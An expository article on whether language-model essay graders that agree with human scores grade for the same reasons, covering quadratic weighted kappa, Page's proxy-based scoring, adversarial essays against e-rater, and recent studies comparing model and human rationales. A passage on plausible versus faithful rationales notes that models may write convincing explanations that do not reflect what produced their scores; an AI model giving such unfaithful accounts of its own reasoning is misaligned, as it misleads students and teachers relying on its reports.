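# Do language models that match human essay scores grade for the same reasons?

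## What would it mean for a model to grade for the same reasons as a person?

Automated essay scoring, the use of software to score student writing, dates from the 1960s. Early programs measured properties such as word count and sentence structure and turned them into a score by formula. Teachers and testing companies can now use a language model, a program trained on very large amounts of text, which can score an essay without first being given examples scored by people. The usual check on such a system is to compare its scores with those of human raters. A close match shows that the scores are similar, but it takes other evidence to show whether the model and the raters base them on the same qualities in the writing.

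Suppose a student writes a letter to the local newspaper about whether computers are good for people. The teacher scores it 4 out of 6 because it takes a position and supports it with adequate reasons. A model also scores it 4, but only because the grammar is clean. It would have given the same score to an equally clean letter with a much weaker argument. Because the scores match, the student concludes that the model can stand in for the teacher. Before the next assignment, the student tests revisions on the model and finds that fixing commas raises the score but adding a detailed example does not. The student spends the evening fixing commas, and the teacher's score doesn't change. The student had wrongly assumed that graders who give the same score have the same reasons for it.

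### How a model grader works

A model grader is a language model that receives a prompt, a single piece of text containing a student's writing, a request for a score, and usually a rubric (the written rules for what earns which score). The template in *LLMs Do Not Grade Essays Like Humans* (Mathew, Taher and colleagues, 2026) is typical and short. It tells the model that it is an essay grading assistant and states the lowest and highest scores allowed. It then gives the question the student answered, the rubric, an instruction to assign a score and justify it by the rubric, and the essay. The reply has two fields, a score and then a rationale (the written reasons that a human or a model gives for a score).

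The order of those two fields matters because a language model writes its reply a small piece at a time, and each piece depends on the text before it. If the score comes first and the model hasn't already worked through the essay in writing, the explanation cannot have produced the score. Some prompts reverse the order and ask for step-by-step reasoning first. That reasoning can influence the score, but it doesn't always do so.

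Setting up a model grader involves other choices. Corsi, Abo-Tabik and colleagues (2026), in *Machine—human agreement in marking undergraduate assignments*, varied three of them for university coursework. They supplied no rubric, a condensed one or the full text. They either told the model how common each grade was or left that out, and in some versions they also warned it against bunching marks in the middle. They asked it to give a mark directly, to mark each criterion (a quality listed in the rubric, such as content or organization), or to choose a degree class and then a mark within it. A model asked to score each criterion will produce those scores, but researchers still have to test whether the scores depend on the criteria.

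This was easier to check with older scoring engines. *Validity Arguments For Constructed Response Scoring Using Generative Artificial Intelligence Applications* (Casabianca, McCaffrey and colleagues at the testing organization ETS, 2025) orders automated scoring methods by transparency. In the most transparent method, specialists pick features that represent the rubric, such as mechanics or development, and fit a simple statistical model that predicts human ratings from them. Anyone can look up how much each feature counts. Prompting a language model is the least transparent method. The user may not know how or why the model produces a score, and unless someone has trained it further on human ratings, its scores have no explicit link to what human raters do.

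### Holistic scores, analytic scores and the construct

Holistic scoring gives the whole text one score. The US National Council on Measurement in Education's *Assessment Glossary* defines analytic scoring as judging each critical dimension of the work separately and then combining the values.

The newspaper letter is a real holistic task from the Automated Student Assessment Prize (ASAP) collection, a public set of essays by students in grades 7 to 10. Mathew and colleagues reprint its rubric. A typical 4 has adequately elaborated reasons with a mix of general and specific details, satisfactory organization, some transitional language and adequate awareness of the audience. No level of the scale includes grammar, spelling or punctuation. Another ASAP task, a story about patience, has an analytic rubric. Raters give 0 to 3 points each for ideas, organization, style and conventions (grammar,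 spelling, capitalization and punctuation), for a total of 0 to 12. The raters of the Chinese-language texts used in *Comparison of Scoring Rationales Between Large Language Models and Human Raters* (Hua, Jiao and Song, 2025) gave each text both a holistic score and separate scores for task completion, delivery and language use.

Analytic scores partly reveal a grader's reasons by giving each criterion its own number. A total of 8 on the patience story might include 3 for ideas and 1 for conventions, or the reverse, and the separate scores show which. But they don't show why the grader chose each number. A rater who likes an essay overall may raise its score on every criterion, which researchers call the halo effect. A model could also give a higher score for ideas because of the same tidy prose that earned points for conventions.

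We need to know what the score should measure before we can call one of these influences a fault. The construct is the ability that a test's designers want to measure. A construct-irrelevant feature is a property of the text that can change the score but isn't part of that ability. Handwriting is the stock example, and *The Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing*, a joint publication of NCME and two other American associations, uses it in a passage about judges. If judges are supposed to apply particular criteria, the *Standards* asks for evidence that they do and that nothing irrelevant sways them. So the testing profession has treated a scorer's reasons as part of what makes a score valid since before language models came along.

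Grammar is a harder case than handwriting. It is irrelevant on a strict reading of the letter's rubric, although a rater could fairly argue that "fluent" and "difficult to read" cover some of it. For the patience story, grammar is part of a criterion worth a quarter of the points. Giving weight to grammar can therefore be a fault on one test and partly correct on another. The model in the opening example also has the opposite fault, which measurement specialists call construct underrepresentation. The argument is most of what the rubric covers, but it has little effect on the model's score.

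### What quadratic weighted kappa counts

The standard measure of agreement between a model's scores and a human's is quadratic weighted kappa, or QWK. It is 1 when the two sets of scores are identical and 0 when they agree no better than chance would have it, and it can fall below 0. The formula is

$$\kappa = 1 - \frac{\sum_{a,b} (a-b)^2\,O_{ab}}{\sum_{a,b} (a-b)^2\,C_{ab}}.$$

Here $O_{ab}$ is the share of essays that the human scored $a$ and the model scored $b$. $C_{ab}$ is the share expected if the two sets of scores were unrelated, which is the share of essays the human scored $a$ multiplied by the share the model scored $b$. The penalty $(a-b)^2$ is the square of the gap between the two scores, so a two-point disagreement carries four times the penalty of a one-point disagreement.

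Take ten invented letters on the 1-to-6 scale, with the letter from the opening example as D:

| Letter | A | B | C | D | E | F | G | H | I | J |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 2 | 3 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 5 | 5 | 6 |
| Model | 2 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 3 | 5 | 4 | 5 |
| Squared gap | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The squared gaps add up to 4, an average of 0.4 per letter. For the chance level, pair each of the teacher's ten scores with each of the model's ten scores, whichever letters they belong to. The hundred pairs have an average squared gap of 2.0, so

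$$\kappa = 1 - \frac{0.4}{2.0} = 0.80.$$

If the model gives letter J a 3 instead of a 5, it still matches the teacher exactly on six of the ten letters. But the squared gaps add up to 12 and the chance level happens to stay at 2.0, so QWK drops to 0.40.

By the usual conventions, 0.80 is a good result. Doewes, Kurdhi and Saxena's *Evaluating Quadratic Weighted Kappa as the Standard Performance Metric* cites a widely used rule that automated scores should reach at least 0.70 agreement with human scores before being used alongside them, but the paper is mostly a warning about the measure. In its example, one rater gives three essays 1, 2, 3 and the other gives them 2, 1, 3, so QWK is 0.50. If both raters give the third essay a 4 instead, QWK rises to 0.78, even though their disagreements are the same. *Beyond Holistic Scores* (2026) adds that the squared penalty is fixed in advance and need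 not reflect what the steps of a rubric mean. The step from 3 to 4 may matter far more to a teacher than the step from 5 to 6, but QWK penalizes both equally.

Human scores are not a perfect target either. Raters tire, misread and slip, so, as Uto (2026) argues in *Has Automated Essay Scoring Reached Sufficient Accuracy?*, even a grader that always returned an essay's true score would fall short of 1 against them. Uto also uses a close approximation that makes it plain what QWK is built from:

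$$\kappa \approx r \cdot \frac{2\,s_T\,s_M}{(m_T-m_M)^2+s_T^2+s_M^2},$$

where $r$ is the correlation between the teacher's scores and the model's, $m_T$ and $m_M$ are the two means, and $s_T$ and $s_M$ are the standard deviations, which measure how widely each grader spreads the scores. For the ten letters $r$ is about 0.84 and the fraction about 0.95, which gives 0.80 again. All five ingredients come from the two rows of scores. The essays themselves do not enter the calculation, and neither does anything that either grader wrote about them. One could swap every rationale for its opposite, or delete them all, and QWK would still be 0.80.

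### Three senses of "reason"

A grader's "reasons" can mean any of three things, and each requires a different kind of evidence.

People who ask whether a model grades for the same reasons as a person may mean the stated reasons, which are whatever the grader says or writes to support the score. The evidence for these is the graders' rationales. A researcher can compare a model's rationales with a teacher's to see which criteria each mentions, and check whether their claims about the essay are true.

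People who ask whether a model grades for the same reasons as a person may want to know which qualities of an essay affect the score. The weight of a quality is how much the score changes when that quality changes and the others stay fixed. If correcting the spelling raises the model's score from 4 to 5 and leaves the teacher's at 4, spelling has weight for the model and none for the teacher, at least on that essay. Graders may not be aware of their own weights. Checking which features go with high scores across many essays gives only weak evidence of these weights, because students who argue well often spell well too, which makes the two influences hard to separate. A counterfactual essay, a copy with one property changed on purpose, gives stronger evidence, but it is difficult to change only one thing. For example, adding an example to an essay also makes it longer.

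Or they may want the process that produced the score. A model computes the score from the text using billions of learned numbers. Researchers can record intermediate values, look for ones that track a criterion such as organization, and alter them to see whether the score changes too. For a teacher, the process is whatever goes on while reading and judging the essay. Researchers have more indirect evidence of it, such as what raters say as they read, where they look, and how long they take.

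A model can match a person in its rationale, its weights or its process without matching in the others. Its rationale may praise an "adequately supported position", repeating words from the rubric it was given, while its score depends only on commas. Its weights can also match the teacher's when its process does not. Suppose the teacher follows the argument, while the model in effect counts phrases like "for example" and "this shows that". Such a count is a shortcut, a surface sign that usually accompanies good work and is used instead of judging it. Deleting a reason from an ordinary letter lowers both scores, because the phrase is deleted with it. Distinguishing the two graders requires an unusual letter that has many connecting phrases but no reasons.

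Agreement on scores does not establish whether a model grades for the same reasons as a person. Corsi and colleagues point out that agreement, unlike the use of evidence, is a property of a population of essays. Since strong arguments and clean grammar tend to appear in the same essays, two graders can weigh them quite differently and still give similar marks. Inferring the same reasons from the same scores therefore requires an extra premise. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) states one, that two models make the same predictions if and only if they use the same reasoning process. The paper lists this as an implicit assumption behind tests of explanations and does not defend it. The premise is strong even for two models that match on every input, and a model and a teacher with a QWK of 0.80 on a sample of essays do not come close to matching that consistently.

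### Plausible and faithful rationales

Much of the appeal of model graders is that they write rationales. Jacovi and Goldberg distinguish a plausible rationale, which convinces its readers, from a faithful one, which accurately reflects what produced the output. The rationale "This letter supports its position with adequate detail" is plausible if the letter does so, but it is faithful only if the detail influenced the model's score of 4.

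Readers can judge whether an explanation is plausible, but not whether it is faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg point out that if people understood the model well enough to recognize a faithful explanation, they would not need the explanation. They conclude that human ratings of explanations measure plausibility, whatever the raters were asked. If a panel of experienced teachers approves of a model's comments, this shows only that they read like good comments. Showing that people work better with the explanations than without them doesn't establish faithfulness either. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words whenever its answer is right and random punctuation marks whenever it is wrong. Users would soon learn to trust the answers with highlighted words, and their decisions would improve, even though those words played no part in any answer. Sun (2026), in *Enhancing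 Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, therefore treats usefulness as a third property, separate from plausibility and faithfulness.

Language models may do better on plausibility than on faithfulness. *Faithfulness vs. Plausibility* (2024) argues that training, which includes rewarding answers that people prefer, makes models' explanations of themselves plausible by default and may make them less faithful. People also give plausible explanations that aren't faithful. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) traces the idea of plausibility to the stories people tell afterwards to justify what they have done, and a teacher can sincerely write "good argument" under a letter whose grade owed much to its neat handwriting. Comparing what a model does with what a teacher says would therefore make almost any model look bad. A fair comparison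 looks at the reasons both of them state and, separately, at how much each feature of an essay actually affects their grades.

One way to test whether a rationale is faithful is erasure, which means removing the part of the essay that the rationale credits and checking whether the score falls. If the model's comment praises the second paragraph and the score is the same without it, the comment was probably not faithful. This inference can fail because it assumes that the parts of an essay contribute independently. If paragraph three repeats a reason given in paragraph two, removing paragraph two may barely change the score. No measure of faithfulness is generally accepted. Jacovi and Goldberg think a strict yes-or-no standard is hopeless because any explanation short enough to read leaves out most of what happened. They would rather ask whether an explanation is faithful enough for a given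 use and a given range of inputs. For a student deciding what to revise, the rationale might only need to name the qualities that affected the score on essays like the student's own.

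## How can two graders agree on scores while weighing essays differently?

Because good arguments and good grammar usually go together, even graders with nearly opposite priorities can agree. A small calculation shows how closely.

### Two graders with opposite weights

Suppose every essay has two ratings, one for content and one for language, which correlate at 0.7 across students. Both ratings have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, so an essay rated 1 for content has better content than about five essays in six. The content grader scores an essay as 0.8 × content + 0.2 × language, and the language grader uses 0.2 × content + 0.8 × language.

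Write the two sets of weights as $w$ and $v$, and collect the variances and the correlation in a matrix $\Sigma$:

$$w=\begin{pmatrix}0.8\\0.2\end{pmatrix},\qquad v=\begin{pmatrix}0.2\\0.8\end{pmatrix},\qquad \Sigma=\begin{pmatrix}1&0.7\\0.7&1\end{pmatrix}.$$

The correlation of the two scores is their covariance divided by the product of their standard deviations:

$$r=\frac{w'\Sigma v}{\sqrt{w'\Sigma w\cdot v'\Sigma v}}.$$

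The numerator has a part that comes from both graders looking at the same quality, 0.8 × 0.2 for content plus 0.2 × 0.8 for language, which makes 0.32. The rest comes from one grader's content going along with the other's language, and it is larger: 0.7 × (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2) = 0.476. Together they make 0.796. Each grader's scores have a variance of 0.8² + 0.2² + 2 × 0.8 × 0.2 × 0.7 = 0.904, so

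$$r=\frac{0.796}{0.904}=0.88.$$

The two graders' scores also have the same average and spread, so by Uto's approximation their QWK would be about 0.88 too, well above the usual 0.70 threshold.

An essay with content 1.5 and language −1 might come from a student who argues well in a second language. The content grader gives it 0.8 × 1.5 − 0.2 × 1 = 1.0, and the language grader gives it 0.2 × 1.5 − 0.8 × 1 = −0.5. If both qualities follow a bell curve, the content grader ranks it above about 85 percent of essays and the language grader ranks it above about 30 percent.

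Few such essays will appear in a test of agreement. The gap between the two scores is always 0.6 × (content − language), so the graders disagree only when content and language differ. Content exceeds language by 2.5 or more in about 6 essays in 10,000. The two differ by 1.25 or more, in either direction, in about one essay in nine.

The result depends heavily on the 0.7, which is an invented figure. With the same weights and other correlations between content and language, the formula gives:

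| Content and language correlate at | 0 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The two graders' scores correlate at | 0.47 | 0.68 | 0.79 | 0.88 | 0.96 |

If one grader looked only at language and another only at content, their scores would still correlate at 0.7. But that figure holds for a particular group of students, and it would fall if they learned to polish their sentences and nothing else, for instance because they had worked out what a grader rewards.

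The example also assumes that both graders perceive the same content and the same language in each essay, that they add the two up, and that they keep the same weights throughout. A teacher who fails any off-topic essay, however well written, isn't adding the two up. Real graders also make random errors, which make different weights harder to notice. Suppose two teachers share the content grader's weights but err enough that their scores correlate at only 0.80. A model with the language grader's weights and no random error would correlate with either teacher at 0.88 × √0.80, or 0.79. The model would agree with the teachers about as well as they agree with each other, even though its weights are the reverse of theirs.

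Models come close to having no random error in this sense. When Corsi and colleagues had three models re-mark 165 university assignments five times, each model gave nearly the same marks each time, with reliability between 0.968 and 0.999, where 1 means identical. But a model can also make the same mistake every time.

### Scoring by proxies

The first essay-scoring program, Project Essay Grade, was a grader of this kind, and its inventor, Ellis Page, knew it. He started the project at the University of Connecticut in December 1964. In *Statistical and Linguistic Strategies in the Computer Grading of Essays*, Page coined "trin" for an intrinsic quality that a human judge cares about, such as apt word choice. A "prox" is a computer measure that approximates a trin, such as the share of uncommon words. The early work aimed to simulate human ratings "without great concern about the way this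 judgment was produced".

At least four teachers rated each of 272 high-school essays, and the program measured thirty proxes in each essay. A regression then found the weights that best predicted the teachers' ratings. The best single predictors were how much word length varied (a correlation of 0.53 with the ratings) and average word length (0.51). The number of commas had a correlation of 0.34, and all thirty proxes together had a correlation of 0.71.

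Page then applied weights derived from 138 essays to 138 others and published a table titled "Which One is the Computer?" It lists the correlations among four teachers and the program, each identified only by a letter. The correlations run from 0.44 to 0.61, and Page considered the five judges indistinguishable for practical purposes. Yet the program largely ignored word order, so shuffling the sentences within each paragraph would have changed hardly any of its counts.

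Page also had 32 English teachers rate 256 essays on ideas, organization, style, mechanics and creativity, with eight ratings per essay. The same thirty counts predicted the ratings for all five traits. After corrections for chance and for the unreliability of the human ratings, the correlation was 0.78 for creativity and 0.69 for mechanics. Word lengths and commas are unlikely to measure creativity better than they measure mechanics. More likely, the creative essays also had richer vocabulary, or good vocabulary had a halo effect on the teachers' ratings. The correlations don't show which explanation is right, but either would let a program score creativity without detecting it.

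ETS has used its own essay-scoring program, e-rater, since 1999. *Automated Essay Scoring With e-rater® V.2* (Attali and Burstein, 2006) describes a version with a small set of meaningful features, whose weights experts can set by judgment instead of by regression. For an ETS study, *Stumping E-Rater* (Powers, Burstein and colleagues, 2001), writing experts wrote essays meant to get a higher or lower score from e-rater than from human raters. They succeeded in 26 of 30 attempts to get a higher score and 10 of 24 attempts to get a lower one, according to *The Research Foundation for the GRE® revised General Test* (Wendler and Bridgeman, 2014). Repeating the same paragraphs several times worked especially well. ETS later added flags that send such essays straight to human raters.

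Les Perelman, a critic of automated scoring at MIT, used a program to deliberately produce essays like the rare one in the example above, with strong proxies and weak writing. *The BABEL Generator and E-Rater* describes this as a demonstration that incoherent prose with the right proxies could earn high scores from several scoring engines. ETS responded with another flag.

The proxies did better with people who were simply taking the test. Wendler and Bridgeman also summarize a study of about 1,700 prospective graduate students that compared essay scores with other signs of writing skill, including samples from the students' courses. Scores that combined one human rater with e-rater tracked these almost as well as scores from two human raters. This is stronger evidence than agreement because it compares the scores with writing outside the test. But these students had no particular reason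 to write in ways that would improve the proxies without improving the essay.

Language models process words in order and aren't limited to a list of features chosen in advance, so they can at least detect a repeated paragraph. They can also match human raters when given only a prompt and a rubric, whereas Page fitted his regression's weights to the teachers' scores. Fitting therefore can't explain such a model's agreement with human raters, but the correlation between qualities of writing still can, because any sensible measure of writing will agree fairly well with any other. Page could print all thirty weights in a table, but researchers have to infer a model grader's weights, for example by relating features of essays to scores, as Mathew and colleagues do.

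### Errors that cancel in the total

Graders can also reach the same total when they disagree on every part of it that matters. Here are two invented sets of scores for one of the patience stories:

| | Ideas | Organization | Style | Conventions | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 3 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 8 |
| Model | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 8 |

If the model scored ideas one point too low and conventions one point too high on every story, every student would get two wrong criterion scores, but the QWK for the totals would still be a perfect 1.

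Errors can partly cancel in the total even when they are independent. Suppose the true scores on four criteria each have a variance of 1 and correlate with each other at 0.7, and the model adds an independent error, also with a variance of 1, to each score. On any one criterion, the model's scores correlate with the true ones at 1/√2, or 0.71. In the total, the errors partly cancel, but the real differences between students add up because essays that are good on one criterion tend to be good on the others. The real variance is 4 + 12 × 0.7 = 12.4 and the error variance is 4, so the totals correlate at √(12.4/16.4) = 0.87. Comparing only totals therefore overstates how closely the model matches the true scores on each criterion.

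Kay, Rutherford and colleagues (2026), in *Can GenAI be trained to mimic human markers of extended written assignments*, found errors that cancelled each other out in real marks. GPT-4o and GPT-5.1 Instant marked 50 first-year bioscience essays on seven criteria, and the university's usual weighting combined these into an overall mark out of 100. The researchers tried four set-ups. In the simplest, the model had only the rubric and the essay. In another, it marked all the essays in one long chat. The other two added human marks, either alone or with the markers' feedback.

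When GPT-4o was given only the rubric and the essay, its overall marks averaged 1.2 points above the human average of 66.1, a difference small enough to be chance. But its marks for presentation averaged 8 points below the human ones, so higher marks on other criteria must have offset them. When GPT-4o marked the essays in one chat, its content marks averaged 16.1 points too high and its overall marks 7.1 too high. Also giving it human marks and feedback led to modest, inconsistent improvements.

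However, the overall marks were similar only on average. Across all the set-ups, the overall mark for a single essay ranged from 24 points below the human mark to 21 above it, and the organization mark ranged from 37 below to 40 above. The models barely separated strong essays from weak ones. For every extra point from the human marker, the predicted model mark rose by about 0.04. On that trend, a model would mark an essay about 16 points higher than a human who gave it 50, and about 13 points lower than a human who gave it 80. A grader that gave every essay 67 would have matched the human average nearly as well. The averages were close because errors cancelled out across criteria and essays, so the study doesn't show a model agreeing with people on individual essays. Some of the gaps may also come from human error, because only one academic marked each essay.

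Kucia, Chakraborty and Wróblewska (2026), in *LLM Essay Scoring Under Holistic and Analytic Rubrics*, compared models' scores with human scores on much larger collections. Their best model, Llama 3.1 70B, reached a QWK of 0.60 on 24,728 school essays with holistic scores, and it scored them 0.05 points lower than people did on average. It did much worse on 6,482 essays by English learners, which had a separate score from 1 to 5 for each of six criteria. With a short prompt that only named the criteria, it scored grammar 1.04 points and conventions 1.05 points lower than people did, with QWKs of 0.20 and 0.22. It scored cohesion 0.12 points lower, with a QWK of 0.57.

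The data can't show whether the holistic score hid the harshness about grammar, because the holistic and analytic scores belong to different essays. Harshness is also different from weight. A grader who takes one point off every essay's grammar score lowers every total equally and doesn't change the ranking. Uto's approximation can roughly separate the two. Given the spread of the scores, a QWK of 0.20 with an offset of 1.04 implies a correlation of about 0.50 between the model's grammar scores and the human ones. Without the offset, QWK would be about 0.49. Most of the gap between grammar and cohesion therefore comes from strictness, which users can correct. Kucia and colleagues recommend estimating the offset from a small set of human-scored essays and subtracting it. For most combinations of model, prompt and criterion in the English-learner collection, five essays were enough to detect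 an offset.

Kucia and colleagues also report that, on the holistic task, the human scores correlated with essay length at 0.71 and the model's at only 0.47. They take this as a sign that the model keeps closer to the rubric, but random error could produce a similar gap. If a grader copied the human scores and added enough random error to bring its correlation with them down to 0.60, its scores would correlate with length at about 0.6 × 0.71, or 0.43. The model's 0.47 is close to that, so it is weak evidence that the model gives length less weight.

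### How closely models match human scores now

In *Agreement Between Large Language Models and Human Raters in Essay Scoring*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) reviewed 65 studies that appeared between January 2022 and August 2025. Across the 38 that reported a QWK, values ranged from 0.00 to 0.97. Most studies reported values above 0.30, but many fell below 0.70. Li and colleagues chose not to calculate an average, partly because some studies gave only their best result while others gave a range. In one study, values ranged from 0.03 to 0.59 depending on the model, prompt and essays. The studies used GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 most often, so the synthesis mainly describes systems that are now several generations old.

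Newer models have not narrowed the range much. *Creating and Evaluating K-12 GenAI Assessment Graders Through Context Engineering* (2026) reports a QWK of 0.951 for GPT-5 on school mathematics answers, most of them scored from 0 to 4. Corsi and colleagues used GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash to grade psychology assignments from three UK universities. The best QWK from any model or combination of models was 0.616 at Cambridge, 0.420 at Nottingham and 0.345 at Manchester Metropolitan. Graders usually have fewer qualities to weigh in a mathematics answer than in a psychology essay, which may explain part of the difference.

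The students' subject cannot explain the differences among the three universities. Corsi and colleagues calculated that the mix of grades accounts for only about 12 percent of the difference in average error between Manchester Metropolitan and Cambridge. The rest must come from the assignments, the students' writing or the human marks. Earlier studies of university marking, mostly in UK psychology, found correlations between markers from 0.47 to 0.93. The best single model at Cambridge reached 0.67, which is within that range.

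Rubrics have mixed effects too. *Reliability of Claude Code as an Agentic AI Grading System* (2026) describes an earlier trial in which ChatGPT-4 scored short medical answers up to 0.47 points too high on a 5-point scale. The excess disappeared when the researchers supplied a question-specific rubric. For Kucia and colleagues' best model, the full rubric raised QWK on the holistic task from 0.53 to 0.60 but lowered it on most of the separate criteria. In Corsi and colleagues' study, the full rubric helped no model and increased Gemini's average error by 1.26 points. If a grader's marks came mainly from applying the rubric, removing it should make them less accurate.

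Agreement among models can't replace agreement with people, because a second model that confirms a mark may share the first one's error. Corsi and colleagues tested three models from different companies, and all three missed the human mark in the same direction on 63 percent of assignments. If their errors had been independent, this would have happened on about 19 percent. The models agreed with each other most at Manchester Metropolitan, where they matched the human markers worst.

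Part of the variation in QWK comes from the average and spread of a grader's marks rather than from how it judges essays. Claude's marks were too low on average, and adding 3.9 points to each, without regrading any essays, raised its QWK across the three universities from 0.393 to 0.459. Then stretching the marks to match the human spread raised QWK to 0.491, although it made the average error worse.

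## Do the reasons that models write resemble those of human raters?

Hua and colleagues directly compared the rationales of models and human raters for 30 short emails in Chinese. Third-year and fourth-year students of Mandarin at US colleges wrote the emails in reply to a friend who asks how the climate is changing where they live and how that affects people. Two certified raters for the Advanced Placement (AP) Chinese exam scored each email from 0 to 6. Seven models also scored the emails and wrote rationales.

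Measured by QWK, GPT-4o agreed with the two human raters about as closely as they agreed with each other. Its scores had a QWK of 0.86 with rater 1 and 0.90 with rater 2, compared with 0.87 between the raters. Claude 3.5 Sonnet came close, at 0.80 and 0.90, and Gemini 1.5 was much lower, at 0.44 and 0.46.

### Comparing rationales by cosine similarity

To compare the rationales, Hua and colleagues used Sentence-BERT, a program that converts a text into a vector, which is a long list of numbers. Texts about similar things get vectors that point in similar directions. Cosine similarity measures how close two directions are:

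$$\cos\theta=\frac{X\cdot Y}{\lVert X\rVert\,\lVert Y\rVert}$$

The formula multiplies the two vectors number by number, adds up the results and divides the sum by the lengths of both vectors. The answer is 1 if the vectors point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they point in opposite directions.

A simplified vector for a comment might have only three numbers: how much the comment is about grammar, how much it is about organization, and whether it praises (positive) or criticizes (negative). "Strong grammar" might be (1, 0, 0.3), "weak grammar" (1, 0, −0.3) and "strong organization" (0, 1, 0.3). The cosine similarity of "strong grammar" and "weak grammar" is (1 − 0.09)/1.09, or 0.83, so two graders who say opposite things about the grammar look almost alike. For "strong grammar" and "strong organization" it is 0.09/1.09, or 0.08, so graders who praise different things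 look unrelated.

Real vectors have hundreds of numbers, none with such a tidy meaning. But programs like Sentence-BERT learn largely from the contexts in which words appear, and "strong" and "weak" appear in much the same contexts. A comment's vector therefore tends to depend more on its topic than on its verdict. How much more depends on the program, and Hua and colleagues don't report testing this.

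The way they prepared the texts made the problem worse. They deleted common function words using the list in the Natural Language Toolkit, a standard software package. That list includes "not" and "no", so "the ideas are not clear" and "the ideas are clear" both become "ideas clear", with a cosine similarity of exactly 1. They also deleted all Chinese characters, including any in words that a grader had quoted from the student's email, so the remaining text was mostly English grading vocabulary.

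### Are the reasons closer when the scores match?

Hua and colleagues conclude that rationales were consistently more similar when a model gave the same score as rater 1. Their own averages don't support this. The number of emails is in brackets:

| Model | Same score | One point apart | Two points apart |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.46 (14) | 0.54 (12) | 0.37 (4) |
| GPT-4 | 0.43 (16) | 0.48 (14) | – |
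| GPT-4o | 0.45 (19) | 0.46 (11) | – |
| Gemini 1.5 | 0.45 (12) | 0.42 (12) | 0.39 (4) |
| Gemini 2.0 | 0.45 (14) | 0.58 (1) | – |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.57 (18) | 0.62 (10) | 0.57 (2) |
| OpenAI o1 | 0.60 (15) | 0.61 (11) | 0.52 (4) |

For six of the seven models, all but Gemini 1.5, the rationales were more alike when the scores differed by one point than when they matched, though Gemini 2.0 had only one email scored one point apart. Without Gemini 2.0, the average gap in similarity is about 0.03, which could be chance with so few emails. Similarity falls when scores are two points apart, but that result is based on only 14 rationales. The safest reading is that a one-point disagreement made no detectable difference to how similar the rationales were.

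The models that agreed best on scores did not write the most similar rationales. GPT-4o had the highest QWK with rater 1, and its rationales had an average similarity of 0.45 across all 30 emails. OpenAI's o1 had a QWK of only 0.66 with the same rater, but its rationales averaged 0.59. Hua and colleagues plotted the rationales in two dimensions and found tighter clusters for emails that scored 5 or 6. But they plotted only rationales whose score matched rater 1's, so the plots can't show whether rationales are more alike when scores match. Rationales for good emails may be alike simply because those emails have fewer kinds of faults to describe.

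It is also hard to say whether 0.45 is high or low. Rater 2's rationales were not available, so the figure can't be compared with the similarity between two people's reasons. The averages also don't show how similar two rationales about different emails would be. Everyone used the same rubric, so a good part of the 0.45 may come from its vocabulary. Rater 1 also prompted the models, using scored examples partly drawn from their own earlier marking, so the models could have imitated the rater whose rationales they were compared with.

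Hua and colleagues say that their findings should not be generalized and that they mainly wanted to demonstrate a method. Jiao, Song and Lee (2026), two of whom also worked on that study, later compared ten models' scores in *Evaluating Rater Effects of Large Language Models in Automated Essay Scoring* but declined to rank the models because the sample was small.

### Counting the problems that graders name

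A more informative method is to break each comment into the points it makes. *LLMs can Perform Multi-Dimensional Analytic Writing Assessments* (Wang, Makarova and colleagues, 2025) did this with 141 literature reviews by graduate students writing in English as a second language. Human assessors had scored each review from 1 to 10 on nine criteria and could add a comment to each score. Three assessors, B, C and F, had covered enough reviews for a comparison. GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3 70B did the same task, and another version of GPT-4o then extracted every writing problem that a comment mentioned or implied.

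Unlike the human assessors, the models commented on every criterion of every review and always found at least one problem. Assessor C commented nearly every time, but only 56 percent of those comments named a problem. The rest were remarks like "Appropriate use of connectors". Assessor B commented on grammar in 92 percent of reviews but on the logic of the structure in only one review. B still had to score the structure of every review, so nearly all of those scores have no stated reason to compare with a model's.

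For assessors C and F, who commented on most criteria, the average number of problems per comment can be set beside the models' numbers. These are the figures when the models answered all nine questions at once:

| | Citation | Introduction, body and conclusion | Logic of structure | Connectors | Grammar | Vocabulary |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assessor C | 2.1 | 0.9 | 1.1 | 0.4 | 2.5 | 1.9 |
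| Assessor F | 2.4 | 1.4 | 0.8 | 0.7 | 1.4 | 2.3 |
| GPT-4o | 2.3 | 3.4 | 2.3 | 1.3 | 1.9 | 2.2 |
| Gemini 1.5 | 2.6 | 3.3 | 1.9 | 2.2 | 2.4 | 2.6 |
| Llama 3 | 2.4 | 3.1 | 2.0 | 1.5 | 2.0 | 2.3 |

The models named about as many problems as the people did with citation, grammar and vocabulary, but two to four times as many with the quality of the introduction, body and conclusion. They also criticized the structure and the connectors (words such as "however" and "therefore") far more. This goes against the common suspicion that models notice only the surface of a text. It could mean that the models saw structural problems that people missed, or that people saw them but didn't write them down. Wang and colleagues favor the second explanation, because structural problems take more effort to explain than a wrong verb. The models may also have produced structural criticism that would fit almost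 any student's literature review.

Connectors are the clearest case of a real difference in judgment. The three human raters gave them average scores between 7.2 and 8.1, while the models' averages in this set-up ranged from 4.5 to 5.5. The models' comments on connectors were also more critical than the human ones. Models and people agreed less on this criterion than on any other.

Wang and colleagues checked whether the problems were real only when a comment offered a concrete correction, such as a new wording. GPT-4 Turbo judged that 88 to 96 percent of the human corrections, and 95 to 100 percent of the models', addressed a problem that was in the text. The researchers reviewed ten human corrections that GPT-4 Turbo had rejected for addressing a problem that wasn't there, and found that the problem was there in six of them. A complaint that the argument lacks a logical order usually comes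 with no correction, so the check provides little evidence about the comments where models and people differed most.

The number of problems listed also depended heavily on how the researchers wrote the prompt. When they put each criterion in a separate prompt, the number of problems in GPT-4o's grammar comments rose from 1.9 to 6.7, but its average grammar score also rose slightly, from 6.4 to 6.7. If each problem had lowered the score, the average should have dropped. The prompts asked for the score before the comment, so GPT-4o may simply list more problems when it has more room to write. Within any one set-up, though, lower scores did go with more problems, for both the models and the human raters.

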